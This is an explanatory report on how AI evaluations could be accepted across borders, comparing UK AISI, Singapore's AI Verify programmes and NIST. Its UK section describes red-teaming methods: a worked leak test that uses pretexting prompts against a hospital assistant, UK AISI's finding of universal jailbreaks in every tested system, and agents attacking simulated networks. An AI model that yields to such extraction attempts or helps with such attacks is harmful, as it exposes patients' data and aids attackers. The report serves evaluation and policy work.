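# Making AI evaluations count across borders: the United Kingdom, Singapore and NIST

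## What it means for one country to accept another's AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks or checks that produces evidence about what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate their own products, specialist firms sell evaluations, and several governments now run them through national institutes. AI products cross borders easily, but most test results are not readily accepted abroad. A company that has paid for a test in London has no right to expect a regulator or customer in Singapore to rely on the report, and may have to pay for much the same work again.

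Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team at a large AI developer writing up its safety tests for the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Regulators have not agreed on a method for such tests, so a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore cannot simply reuse the write-up. Unless someone sets a common format, the team has to prepare five packages instead of one. The concern is common. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, warns of a patchwork of overlapping regimes if every government develops its own standards. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes an initiative whose backers want a test run in Nairobi to count for as much in New York.

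These writers want countries to accept each other's AI evaluations, but "accept" can mean very different commitments. A Singapore regulator who accepts a British evaluation might be agreeing to use British definitions, relying on British measurements, or allowing a product to be sold because a British authority already has.

### The bodies involved

The main public tester in Britain is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the security risks of the most advanced models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, carry out this work. The foundation's mission, according to its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, is to give people access to reliable AI testing.

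The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance on measurement. It also coordinates standards and product-checking practices across American government, according to NIST's *Conformity assessment*. Its AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

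Two international groupings also matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) dates from November 2024. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, it now concentrates on the science behind evaluation. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and some have run tests together. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies in which national delegations vote on technical standards, and they share a committee on AI.

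### Testing, certifying and accrediting

Trade in ordinary goods already has a vocabulary for all this, and an electric kettle is enough to explain it.

A kettle maker starts from a standard, which is a written document, agreed through a body such as the IEC, that sets requirements or methods. A kettle standard might limit how hot the handle may get. In testing, a laboratory measures sample kettles by the set procedure and records the measurements in a test report. A certification body, independent of the maker and the buyer, then reviews the report, decides whether the kettle meets the standard, and issues a certificate if it does. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, defines certification as a third party's statement that an object meets stated requirements. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a "declaration". Conformity assessment means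 demonstrating that something meets stated requirements, whether by testing, inspection or certification.

Accreditation covers the laboratory or certifier that assessed a product, such as a kettle, rather than the product itself. An authoritative body examines that organisation and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent at particular tasks. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this work.

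The maker gains access to other markets. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) describes how the IEC's scheme for electrical goods works in more than fifty countries, including the UK, Singapore and the US. The maker sends its certificate and test report to a certification body in the country where it wants to sell. That body reviews the papers and grants its own national mark, normally without testing the product again. Countries may keep "national differences" from the common standard, and the first laboratory can test for those at the same time. Members rely on the first laboratory because they inspect one another's competence.

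Unlike the evaluation of a kettle, most AI evaluation ends with a measurement, often with no agreed requirement to compare it against and therefore nothing to certify. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) points out that tests of the most advanced models often look for dangerous abilities that the developer hopes not to find, which is different from verifying that a product is safe or reliable. Britain prefers the broader term "AI assurance", which covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, so a British "assurance report" does not necessarily include a pass or fail.

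Some AI models also change every week, whereas a kettle made in June is the same product as the sample from January. ITU notes that a certificate issued once a year quickly becomes outdated.

### Model, application, management system

A second confusion is about what the assessor examined. Take an assistant that answers hospital staff's questions about patients. It runs on a model, the trained system that a developer supplies. The hospital's contractor has built an application, which combines the model with instructions, filters, a link to patient records and a screen for the nurse to read. There is also a management system behind both, meaning the organisation's procedures for handling AI, such as who approves a change and who investigates a complaint. An assessor can examine any of these, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

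A hospital's AI application may fetch the wrong patient's file even if its underlying model, tested alone, scores well on general medical questions. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark datasets, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most often they used test data made for the particular use. The foundation says this is because connecting a model to existing data and processes creates more points of failure, and because a clinic tolerates less error than a customer service desk. The pilot was small, and it recorded which tests the testers chose, not how well a model's scores predict an application's behaviour. Still, the testers had good reason to reuse an existing test if one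 had met their needs.

An application's safe behavior also doesn't show that the model inside it is safe. The application can behave perfectly because its filters catch everything, while the model would still help with a cyberattack if someone used it without those filters.

Certifying a management system is further still from measuring how an AI system performs. A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that ISO and IEC publish for AI management systems, is evidence that an organisation runs its AI work in an orderly way. It doesn't show how often a hospital's assistant gets a dose wrong. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) describes a persistent gap between high-level standards or policy frameworks and technical performance. MLCommons, an industry association that makes AI benchmarks, had an interest in saying this because it was announcing a programme to fill that gap,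 but the argument still holds.

Existing accreditation arrangements suit management systems best. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and it placed certification of AI products outside its scope. UKAS describes its work on this as a global project. The AI certificate with the best early prospects of acceptance abroad may therefore be one that covers an organisation's management system rather than a model or application.

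### Five levels of acceptance

Suppose a British firm tests the hospital assistant by trying 500 times to extract another patient's data, and succeeds six times. Singapore could accept this work at any of five levels.

1. Shared vocabulary: testers in both countries mean the same thing by "data leakage".
2. Shared method: testers in both countries use the same prompts, settings and scoring rules, and each runs the test for itself.
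3. Test data: the Singapore side relies on the figure of six leaks in 500 attempts without running the test again.
4. Conclusion: the Singapore side relies on the British finding that the assistant leaks rarely enough to meet the requirement.
5. Permission: a Singapore hospital may use the assistant because a British authority has allowed British hospitals to use it.

The order reflects how much the accepting country gives up. If it shares only a vocabulary, it still designs and runs its own test. If it shares a method, it still runs the test itself, so careless testing abroad does it no harm. If it accepts another country's data, it can no longer catch a badly run test, but it still decides how many leaks are too many. If it accepts the conclusion, it gives up that decision too, though it can still keep the product out for its own reasons. It loses that last safeguard if it accepts another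 country's permission.

Even the modest levels of acceptance take work. ISO, NIST, the ITU and others each publish vocabularies for risk and evidence, but the ITU reports that these overlap only partly and that translating between them is slow and error-prone. It also reports that laboratories running deeper safety tests rarely have compatible protocols.

The big step is accepting another country's test data, because a country then relies for the first time on work it did not do. It has to believe that the foreign tester was competent and honest, had enough access to the system, and tested the same version that is now on offer. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reflects this difference in its scheme for cooperation between UK AISI and the EU's AI Office. It lists sharing evaluation methods under communication, which asks neither side to change what it does, and mutual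 recognition of results under collaboration, the closest of its four degrees of engagement.

A shared method helps but is not necessary. Christoph proposes that evaluation reports state at least the model version, the evaluator's access, the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether a report was good enough, even if its method was unfamiliar. This would commit governments to less than a promise to recognise each other's results. However, a careful description of a test does not prove that the tester carried it out well.

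Accepting a conclusion also requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. If Britain required a leak rate below 2 per cent and Singapore one below 1 per cent, six leaks in 500 (1.2 per cent) would pass in Britain and fail in Singapore, even if neither country had made a mistake. The ITU cites joint testing by Japan and the UK as an example of how countries' different risk thresholds can affect such work.

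A country can accept foreign certification in two ways, which require different amounts of trust. The foreign certifier can apply the importing country's rule, or the importing country can treat the foreign rule as equal to its own. Asia-Pacific governments separated the two in their 1998 arrangement on telecommunications equipment. APEC's guide for industry explains that members accept each other's test reports in the first phase and each other's certifications in the second, in both cases against the importing member's requirements. The arrangement states that neither phase amounts to accepting another member's standards. Members that want to accept each other's standards can use a separate arrangement. An AI agreement limited to test reports or certificates could likewise leave each country's thresholds unchanged, provided each country had written them down.

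Permission differs from a conclusion. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, reproduced by Germany's metrology institute, PTB, defined approval as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. A certificate does not grant that permission, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. An authority granting permission also considers the law, the likely benefits and who will answer for harm, and a sovereign government has little reason to defer to another on those questions. UK AISI cannot give such permission, so a foreign regulator can rely on its measurements and perhaps its conclusions, but has no licence to recognise. Thurnherr and colleagues record that the institute neither oversees the application of rules nor investigates breaches, whereas the AI Office does both.

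### Who does the accepting when testing is voluntary

Most of this testing is voluntary. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, lists its agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as a presidential order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. ISO and IEC standards are also voluntary, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that they can become binding when lawmakers refer to them in regulation. The EU is the large exception. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and can be enforced from August 2026.

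Where no law requires a test, the people who accept or reject a foreign evaluation are mostly private. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade body techUK, reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers weigh it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts. Regulators can also use their discretion. A health regulator may give a foreign test report whatever weight seems right, and no treaty requires or forbids this.

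Kettles work partly this way too. According to IECEE, retailers and buyers commonly accept its certificates directly as proof of safety, with no second national mark. Private acceptance is quick to arrange and doesn't require any government to give anything up. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that a standard test could cut a company's costs even if one country made it compulsory and another left it optional. Companies are trying to organise something similar for AI, though so far it is only a plan. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is meant to write specifications for passing a supplier's evidence to the firms that build on its product, so that they don't have to assess everything from scratch. Armilla AI, a member that works in AI insurance, said shared criteria would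 let underwriters price the risk.

Private acceptance is weak because it binds nobody else. One bank may rely on a British report that another bank rejects, and both may struggle to tell a good report from a bad one. The UK government conceded in 2025 that the quality of what is sold in its own assurance market was unclear, and a buyer in Singapore has even less information for judging it.

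## The United Kingdom: state testing of frontier models and a private assurance market

Britain has no general law on AI. Existing regulators apply existing law in their own fields, so health regulators oversee medical products that use AI and financial regulators oversee lending models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls this approach adaptable and grounded in context, but warns that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to make it work.

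The United Kingdom must therefore rely on evidence from testing for some of the purposes that rules serve elsewhere. Ministers can find out what a model is capable of without first settling in law what it is allowed to do. A regulator with no AI rule to apply can ask for a test report, and so can a hospital's procurement team.

Two separate groups produce this evidence. UK AISI tests "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, for security risks. Private firms sell assurance to the companies that build or buy AI products of every kind, and the government is trying to make that market larger and more trustworthy.

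### The missing AI bill

An earlier plan would have given state testing a legal footing. The Tony Blair Institute's researchers cited media reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

Britain still had no such law in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee found ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Among them, nobody had defined which risks were acceptable, and the government had no statutory power to obtain a model for testing, no independent check on developers' safety claims and no power to halt a release. The committee wanted legislation on known risks, alongside a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

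Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a mandatory testing law in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. He warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026), including the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

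The minister and the MPs both start from the fact that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models. Reynolds concludes that a British law would achieve little and might drive those firms away. The committee observes that the firms are outside British jurisdiction and concludes that Britain should not depend on their goodwill. The risk of driving firms away depends largely on what a law would require. A developer that already lets UK AISI test its models would lose little if the testing became compulsory, and it seems unlikely to give up the British market for that reason. Reynolds's worry is more plausible for a law that includes a power to block releases, because that is a bigger threat to developers.

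### How UK AISI tests a model

Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to testing before release. But Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned about press reports that the institute had been unable to obtain some developers' models in time. In 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation still doesn't guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

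Assessors' access also varies, from reading documents to "white box" access, which lets them study the model's inner workings. Developers worry about giving away trade secrets. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where outsiders can run tests without taking confidential material away. The UK government reports that UK AISI has piloted enclaves with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

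When UK AISI changed its name in February 2025, the minister responsible told Parliament that its work would include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. The minister said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which the department handled elsewhere. A foreign regulator worried about discrimination in hiring will therefore find little help in the institute's results.

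The institute borrows expertise for some of these subjects. DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute* describes work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on AI's "dual-use" scientific abilities, which serve both research and weapons. The institute also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre. The letter also covers possible future loss of control, in which AI systems operate without human checks and balances.

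**Picking the methods.** In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute set out four kinds of test:

- Automated tests put large sets of questions to a model and score the answers by program. They are cheap and broad, which makes them a good first look.
- Agent tasks give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line, and record how far it gets by itself.
- In expert red teaming, specialists attack the model's safeguards or try to extract dangerous help from it.
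- Human uplift studies compare people who have the AI model with people who have only ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference between the groups is the "uplift".

The methods measure different aspects of the same danger. A high score on an automated virology test shows that a model has the knowledge, but a novice using it might still fail at the laboratory bench because the model explains badly or the novice asks the wrong things. An uplift study directly measures how well novices do with the model's help, but it needs recruits, supervision and often months of work. New models arrive every few weeks, so the institute cannot run a study for each one.

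A model often performs worse in a test than it would for a determined user. Testers therefore try better instructions, add tools, allow several attempts and let the model work for longer. They call this capability elicitation. It matters most when the aim is to rule out a danger, because a failure under poor conditions is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, so two competent teams can put different amounts of effort into testing the same model and report different abilities.

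The institute gives its findings directly to developers, who can act on them before release. The public gets research papers, software and summaries of results, with much of the sensitive detail removed. The institute also publishes advice for other evaluators. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, October 2026) reported new technical guidance from the institute on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. The institute doesn't issue certificates. It has described its testing as a secondary check, which leaves the developer responsible for the decision to release.

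### Inspect, the institute's testing software

UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024, so anyone can use it for free. An Inspect test has three main parts.

The *dataset* is a list of samples. Each sample has an input, such as a question, and usually a target, which is the answer or grading guidance. The *solver* turns the input into an output. A simple solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply, while a more elaborate one adds instructions, supplies tools, or runs the model as an agent for hundreds of steps. The *scorer* marks the output by comparing it with the target. It might look for an exact piece of text, or have a second model grade the answer against written criteria.

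To check whether the hospital assistant from the previous section leaks record numbers, a tester adds an invented patient with the record number 40417 to a set of test records. The dataset holds 500 requests designed to obtain that number, including one from a user who pretends to be the patient's daughter. The target in every sample is 40417. The solver sends each request to the assistant and, if the assistant refuses, presses it with up to three more messages. The scorer searches the replies for 40417 and counts a leak if it appears. If it appears in six conversations, the leak rate is 1.2 per cent.

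If a colleague changed the solver to send ten follow-up messages instead of three, the rate might rise to 3 per cent, even with the same dataset, scorer and assistant. The scorer also misses a leak if the assistant reveals the patient's diagnosis but leaves out the record number.

Both points are easier to spot in an Inspect file than in a written summary. This is the software's main value to another country. A tester in Singapore could run the British file on the same version of the assistant and see whether the figure comes out about the same, which is the second of the five levels of acceptance. But Inspect doesn't make results comparable by itself, because two teams that fill in its slots differently will get different measurements.

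### What the tests have found

The institute's work on cyberattacks shows how much results depend on the solver's settings. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers built two simulated computer networks and set AI agents to attack them. The larger one copied a company's network, and a complete attack took 32 steps, which the researchers estimated would take a human expert 14 hours. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and gave each a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

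With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by as much as 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the person running the attack.

The trend across models is worrying, and more capable models have come out since. But the budget result may matter more to another government. The figure of about ten steps for Claude Opus 4.6 holds for only one budget. The simulation was also easier than a real target in one respect, because nobody was defending the network. A regulator relying on the figures would need to know both facts.

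Red-teaming results are even harder to use in another country. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI described a search for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Its experts found one in every system they tested. Finding one took them about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is good evidence that some developers' safeguards improved. But it measures one team's working time, and a more skilled or luckier team in another country might need an hour.

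Institute researchers also helped measure how far conversations with AI models change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and changes to the model's instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference than either. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

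Sampling error is a small problem with that many participants, but Singapore could not simply adopt the numbers, because they describe British adults and voters elsewhere may respond differently. The cyber tests avoid this problem because a simulated network behaves the same way in any country.

### The market for private assurance

Most organisations that use AI will never deal with UK AISI. A bank that wants someone to check its lending model has to hire a firm such as BSI, the British standards body. BSI's auditing service examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended, and uses an international standard to measure bias.

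In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government estimated that the assurance market had 524 companies and was worth £1.01 billion in 2024. That figure is gross value added, roughly the value of the firms' output minus what they buy in. About 12,500 people work in the sector. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to wider use of AI. That would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years.

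A foreign buyer looking for an outside assessor has far fewer than 524 to choose from. The same roadmap gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms from a November 2024 analysis, and says independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

Buyers also have little information to help them choose. The government found it hard to judge the quality of existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them. It also cited World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

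The roadmap committed the government to four actions:

1. Bring together a consortium to build an AI assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics.
2. Develop a framework of the skills that assurance work requires.
3. Map the information that assessors need from their clients, as a basis for guidelines.
4. Set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new assurance methods.

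Three of the four concern the people who do the work and what they are able to see. The government preferred to start with these because it judged the market too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms.

The action on information deals with assessors' difficulty getting the material they need, which may include training data, the model's parameters, records of changes and documents on who oversees the system. Clients hold these back to protect commercial secrets, or because they don't know what the assessor needs and fear handing over too much. A bank that bought its model from someone else may not have the material at all. UK AISI can often negotiate with the developer directly, but a small assurance firm has much less bargaining power.

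Progress has been slow. The consortium launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, and techUK, a trade body, leads its industry advisory group. Its first-year tasks are the code, the skills framework and the information map, and a certification scheme for individual AI auditors may follow. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for an event that September to review progress, reported that work on all three tasks was under way. techUK still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework and of any professional body among the sector's problems.

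### The Centre for AI Measurement

The largest concrete investment is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Teddington, which the government announced in January 2026. NPL is Britain's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. Laboratories like it keep units consistent between countries, so that a kilogram in London is the same as a kilogram in Singapore.

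DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT, or £12.6 million including VAT, for the four years from April 2026. The department awarded the contract directly. The Centre is to speed up the development of new testing tools, research good practice with a focus on highly capable systems, help companies validate assurance products, and share knowledge with the sector and international partners.

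It is unclear how this money relates to the Innovation Fund. NPL calls the Centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future of the industry* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of that sum, about £500,000 is left for everyone else, before VAT. The roadmap promised a first round of applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still inviting its members to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

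The leak test illustrates the Centre's scientific purpose. Given six leaks in 500 attempts, the assistant's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6 per cent through chance alone, so a regulator with a limit of 2 per cent could not be confident that the assistant had met it. Metrologists insist on stating such ranges, but many AI test reports leave them out. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, adds that a prospective user needs to know the test conditions and how far the results apply in a new setting, since the same system may run on different data with different degrees of human oversight.

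The Centre has to start by defining what it is measuring, which NPL names as part of the work. NPL can't simply carry over its methods from physical measurement. A laboratory can trace an object's weight through a chain of comparisons to an agreed definition of the kilogram, but there is no agreed unit of "persuasiveness" or "tendency to leak".

The Centre is still at an early stage. It opened a call for evidence in September 2026, partly to decide which testing problems to take on first, and closed it on 9 October. NPL set the official launch for 10 November. The programme, NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, listed an introduction to the Centre's mission and first projects, news of future funding opportunities, and two short talks on measurement protocols for AI. These are only plans, and a published protocol that laboratories abroad could use would be more useful to other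 countries than anything in the launch programme.

### Who is responsible for what

DSIT wrote the roadmap, signed the Centre's contract and housed UK AISI, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke it up in July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, UK AISI and overall AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

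The government's fact sheet on the changes doesn't mention AI assurance. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had admitted parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one. BIST seems to have taken over assurance, since NPL's launch programme lists Catherine Page as the government keynote speaker. She is a deputy director at BIST who leads on AI use across the economy and the growth of the British AI sector. If BIST does have assurance, the two halves of British AI testing, which used to share a department, now fall under different ones.

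State testing and the private assurance market already differed greatly in what they covered. In the roadmap, the government says that UK AISI concentrates on security risks from advanced AI and on developers' evaluations, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain". That chain includes model developers, the firms that build products on their models, and the organisations that use those products.

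Neither state testing nor private assurance fully covers the hospital assistant. UK AISI may have tested whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack, but it has no reason to check whether the assistant mixes up two patients. A private firm can check that, but it will usually see only the institute's public summary and have no access to the model's inner workings, so it must test the product from outside and largely from scratch. If the developer then updates the model, neither tester has a duty to warn the other that an old result may no longer hold.

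State testing and private assurance have some links. techUK names both NPL and UK AISI as anchors of the roadmap's work on measurement, and a deputy director of the institute was on the programme for NPL's launch. Methods could spread through these links fairly soon. An assurance firm can already write its tests in Inspect, and the Centre could teach it to report uncertainty properly. Findings are harder to pass on, because the institute obtains them under voluntary arrangements with developers, who might share less if the results went to private firms.

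British documents use the word "evaluation" in different ways. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the public sector, uses "evaluation" for checks on a model and "testing" for checks on the whole system that contains it, including data flows and user interfaces. Elsewhere in government, "evaluation" covers both. A Singapore hospital that asked for the assistant's British evaluation might therefore receive a summary of the model's hacking skills from one source or a report on wrong answers about patients from another.

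## Singapore: voluntary testing of the applications that businesses deploy

Singapore, like Britain, has no general AI law and relies on voluntary testing. UK AISI looks for dangers in the most advanced models, while Singapore's programmes mostly help a hospital or a bank decide whether an AI product is trustworthy enough to use.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, explained the reasoning in a September 2026 LinkedIn post, which AsiaOne covered in *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). She compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers expect to arrive safely because of enormous effort on manufacturing, maintenance and airspace, backed by hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations. She argued that aviation would never have grown without that assurance. She expects AI to need something similar in time, but the safeguards still need research,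 so Singapore will build them while it adopts AI.

Aviation is an odd model for voluntary testing because aircraft inspections are mandatory. Teo's argument works better as an argument about timing. Aviation rules are based on decades of knowledge about how aircraft fail, and much less is known about how AI applications fail. Voluntary tests are one way to find out before deciding what to require.

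The government may still adopt firmer rules. A minister told Parliament that current guidelines and regulations already cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Regulators of critical infrastructure already work with operators on safeguards, some of them compulsory. That same week, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Singapore was studying tougher measures for the riskiest uses.

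### AI Verify: process checks and technical tests

IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission announced AI Verify in May 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk*. Companies use it to assess their own AI systems, or bring in a third party to do so. It consists of a testing framework and a software toolkit. The framework groups eleven principles under five pillars:

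| Pillar | Principles |
|---|---|
| Transparency about the use of AI | Transparency |
| Understanding how a model reaches a decision | Explainability; repeatability and reproducibility |
| Safety and resilience | Safety; security; robustness |
| Fairness | Fairness; data governance |
| Human management and oversight | Accountability; human agency and oversight; inclusive growth and societal and environmental well-being |

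A company shows that it follows these principles in two ways. In a process check, it records whether it has taken steps such as assessing a system's risks before launch, and keeps documents to prove it. In a technical test, software runs the system on data and measures the result. The toolkit has technical tests for explainability, robustness and fairness. No program can measure accountability, so the company provides documents about who supervises the system.

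Fairness needs both kinds of evidence. Suppose a company uses AI to shortlist job applicants. One stated outcome under the fairness principle is that the system makes the same decision when an attribute such as the applicant's sex changes. Outcome 7.2 is that the company tests for potential bias.

The process starts with the company writing down which groups it will compare and what it counts as fair. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes two tests that it could then run:

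- *Parity testing* compares results across groups. If the system shortlists 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 24 per cent, and the ratio between them is 0.8.
- *Perturbation testing* changes one attribute and leaves everything else alone. The company switches the stated sex on all 400 applications, runs them again and counts how many decisions change.

The evidence is then the written definition of fairness, the test data, the two results and a record of what the company did about them.

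The two tests can give different results. If more men than women hold a certificate that the system rewards, the shortlist will be unequal even though switching the applicant's sex changes no decisions. The company then has to judge whether the job needs the certificate, because no test can determine that.

AI Verify doesn't have a pass mark either. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that AI Verify's designers wanted an objective measurement and hoped that each industry would work out its own thresholds. A British buyer who receives an AI Verify report therefore gets test data, the third of the five levels of acceptance, and has to decide whether a ratio of 0.8 is good enough.

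The original toolkit covered models that sort or predict, such as one that approves loans, but not generative AI, which produces text or images and has no fixed list of possible answers. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had to work out separately how to test generative AI.

### The 2025 pilot

One way they learned was by watching specialist firms test real products. The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 testing firms, started in February 2025. Almost all the applications were already in use. Staff used twelve of them and customers or the public used five. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives details of most of the cases, including these:

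| Deployer | Application | Tester | A risk that concerned the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | Softserve | Wrong facts or follow-up advice for a patient |
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealth management clients | PwC | Breaking rules on investment advice |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly | Unfair bias |
| NCS | Assistant for rewriting software | Parasoft | Poor or insecure code |
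| Fourtitude | Chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities | AIDX | Offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities |
| Checkmate | Checker for scams and false claims | Advai | Attackers getting it to label scams as genuine |

The hospital's application extracts key facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up under a standard medical guideline. Softserve added two tests to the obvious one of comparing the application's final output with what a doctor would have written. It compared the extracted facts with a correct list, and it used an ordinary program to run those facts through the guideline's decision tree and see what recommendation should follow.

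The extra tests show where an error comes from. If the application misses a polyp in a colonoscopy report, it may still recommend the right follow-up by luck, and a test of the recommendation alone would miss the fault. The AI Verify Foundation notes more generally that a standard measure of summary quality may give every fact equal weight, even though getting the number of polyps wrong could make the whole summary useless.

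Test data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 pairings. Hospitals and banks hold sensitive records that they can't easily hand over, and old records often need new labels from an expert. Many testers generated artificial data instead. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and a typical exercise took the two sides 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. A bank can spare that much time, though a small clinic may not be able to.

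Fourteen testers used a language model to judge the application's answers, because people can't read thousands of them. Thirteen used human reviewers, often to check the automated judge. In an article for the report, PwC's Leigh Bates warned that a judge model may favour answers from a model of the same family, though PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

Participants wanted standards under which two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. The pilot can't show how far testers are from that, because nearly every application had only one tester. Two firms examined Changi Airport's chatbot, but they did different jobs. One attacked it, and the other simulated ordinary travellers. Three pairings reported trouble repeating their own results.

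IMDA and the foundation also chose not to see the test results. The report shows how firms test, but readers cannot tell from it whether the 17 applications performed well.

### The Sandbox

A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers and offers guidance. The tester then examines the application on the tester's or the deployer's systems, since the sandbox has no software environment of its own.

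The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) requires the tested application to be in use or intended for use, so testing only the underlying model does not qualify. Participants publish a description of the risks, methods, thresholds and difficulties, but the results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester. Regulators may observe if the participant agrees, but participants should not expect regulatory certainty in return.

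Participants in Singapore's global AI testing sandbox don't have to follow IMDA's testing guide or use its tools, though IMDA asks them to explain why if they don't. Two participants could therefore produce test reports that have little in common. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* describes companies testing against shared benchmarks instead of fragmented national rules, but the sandbox's terms don't guarantee that.

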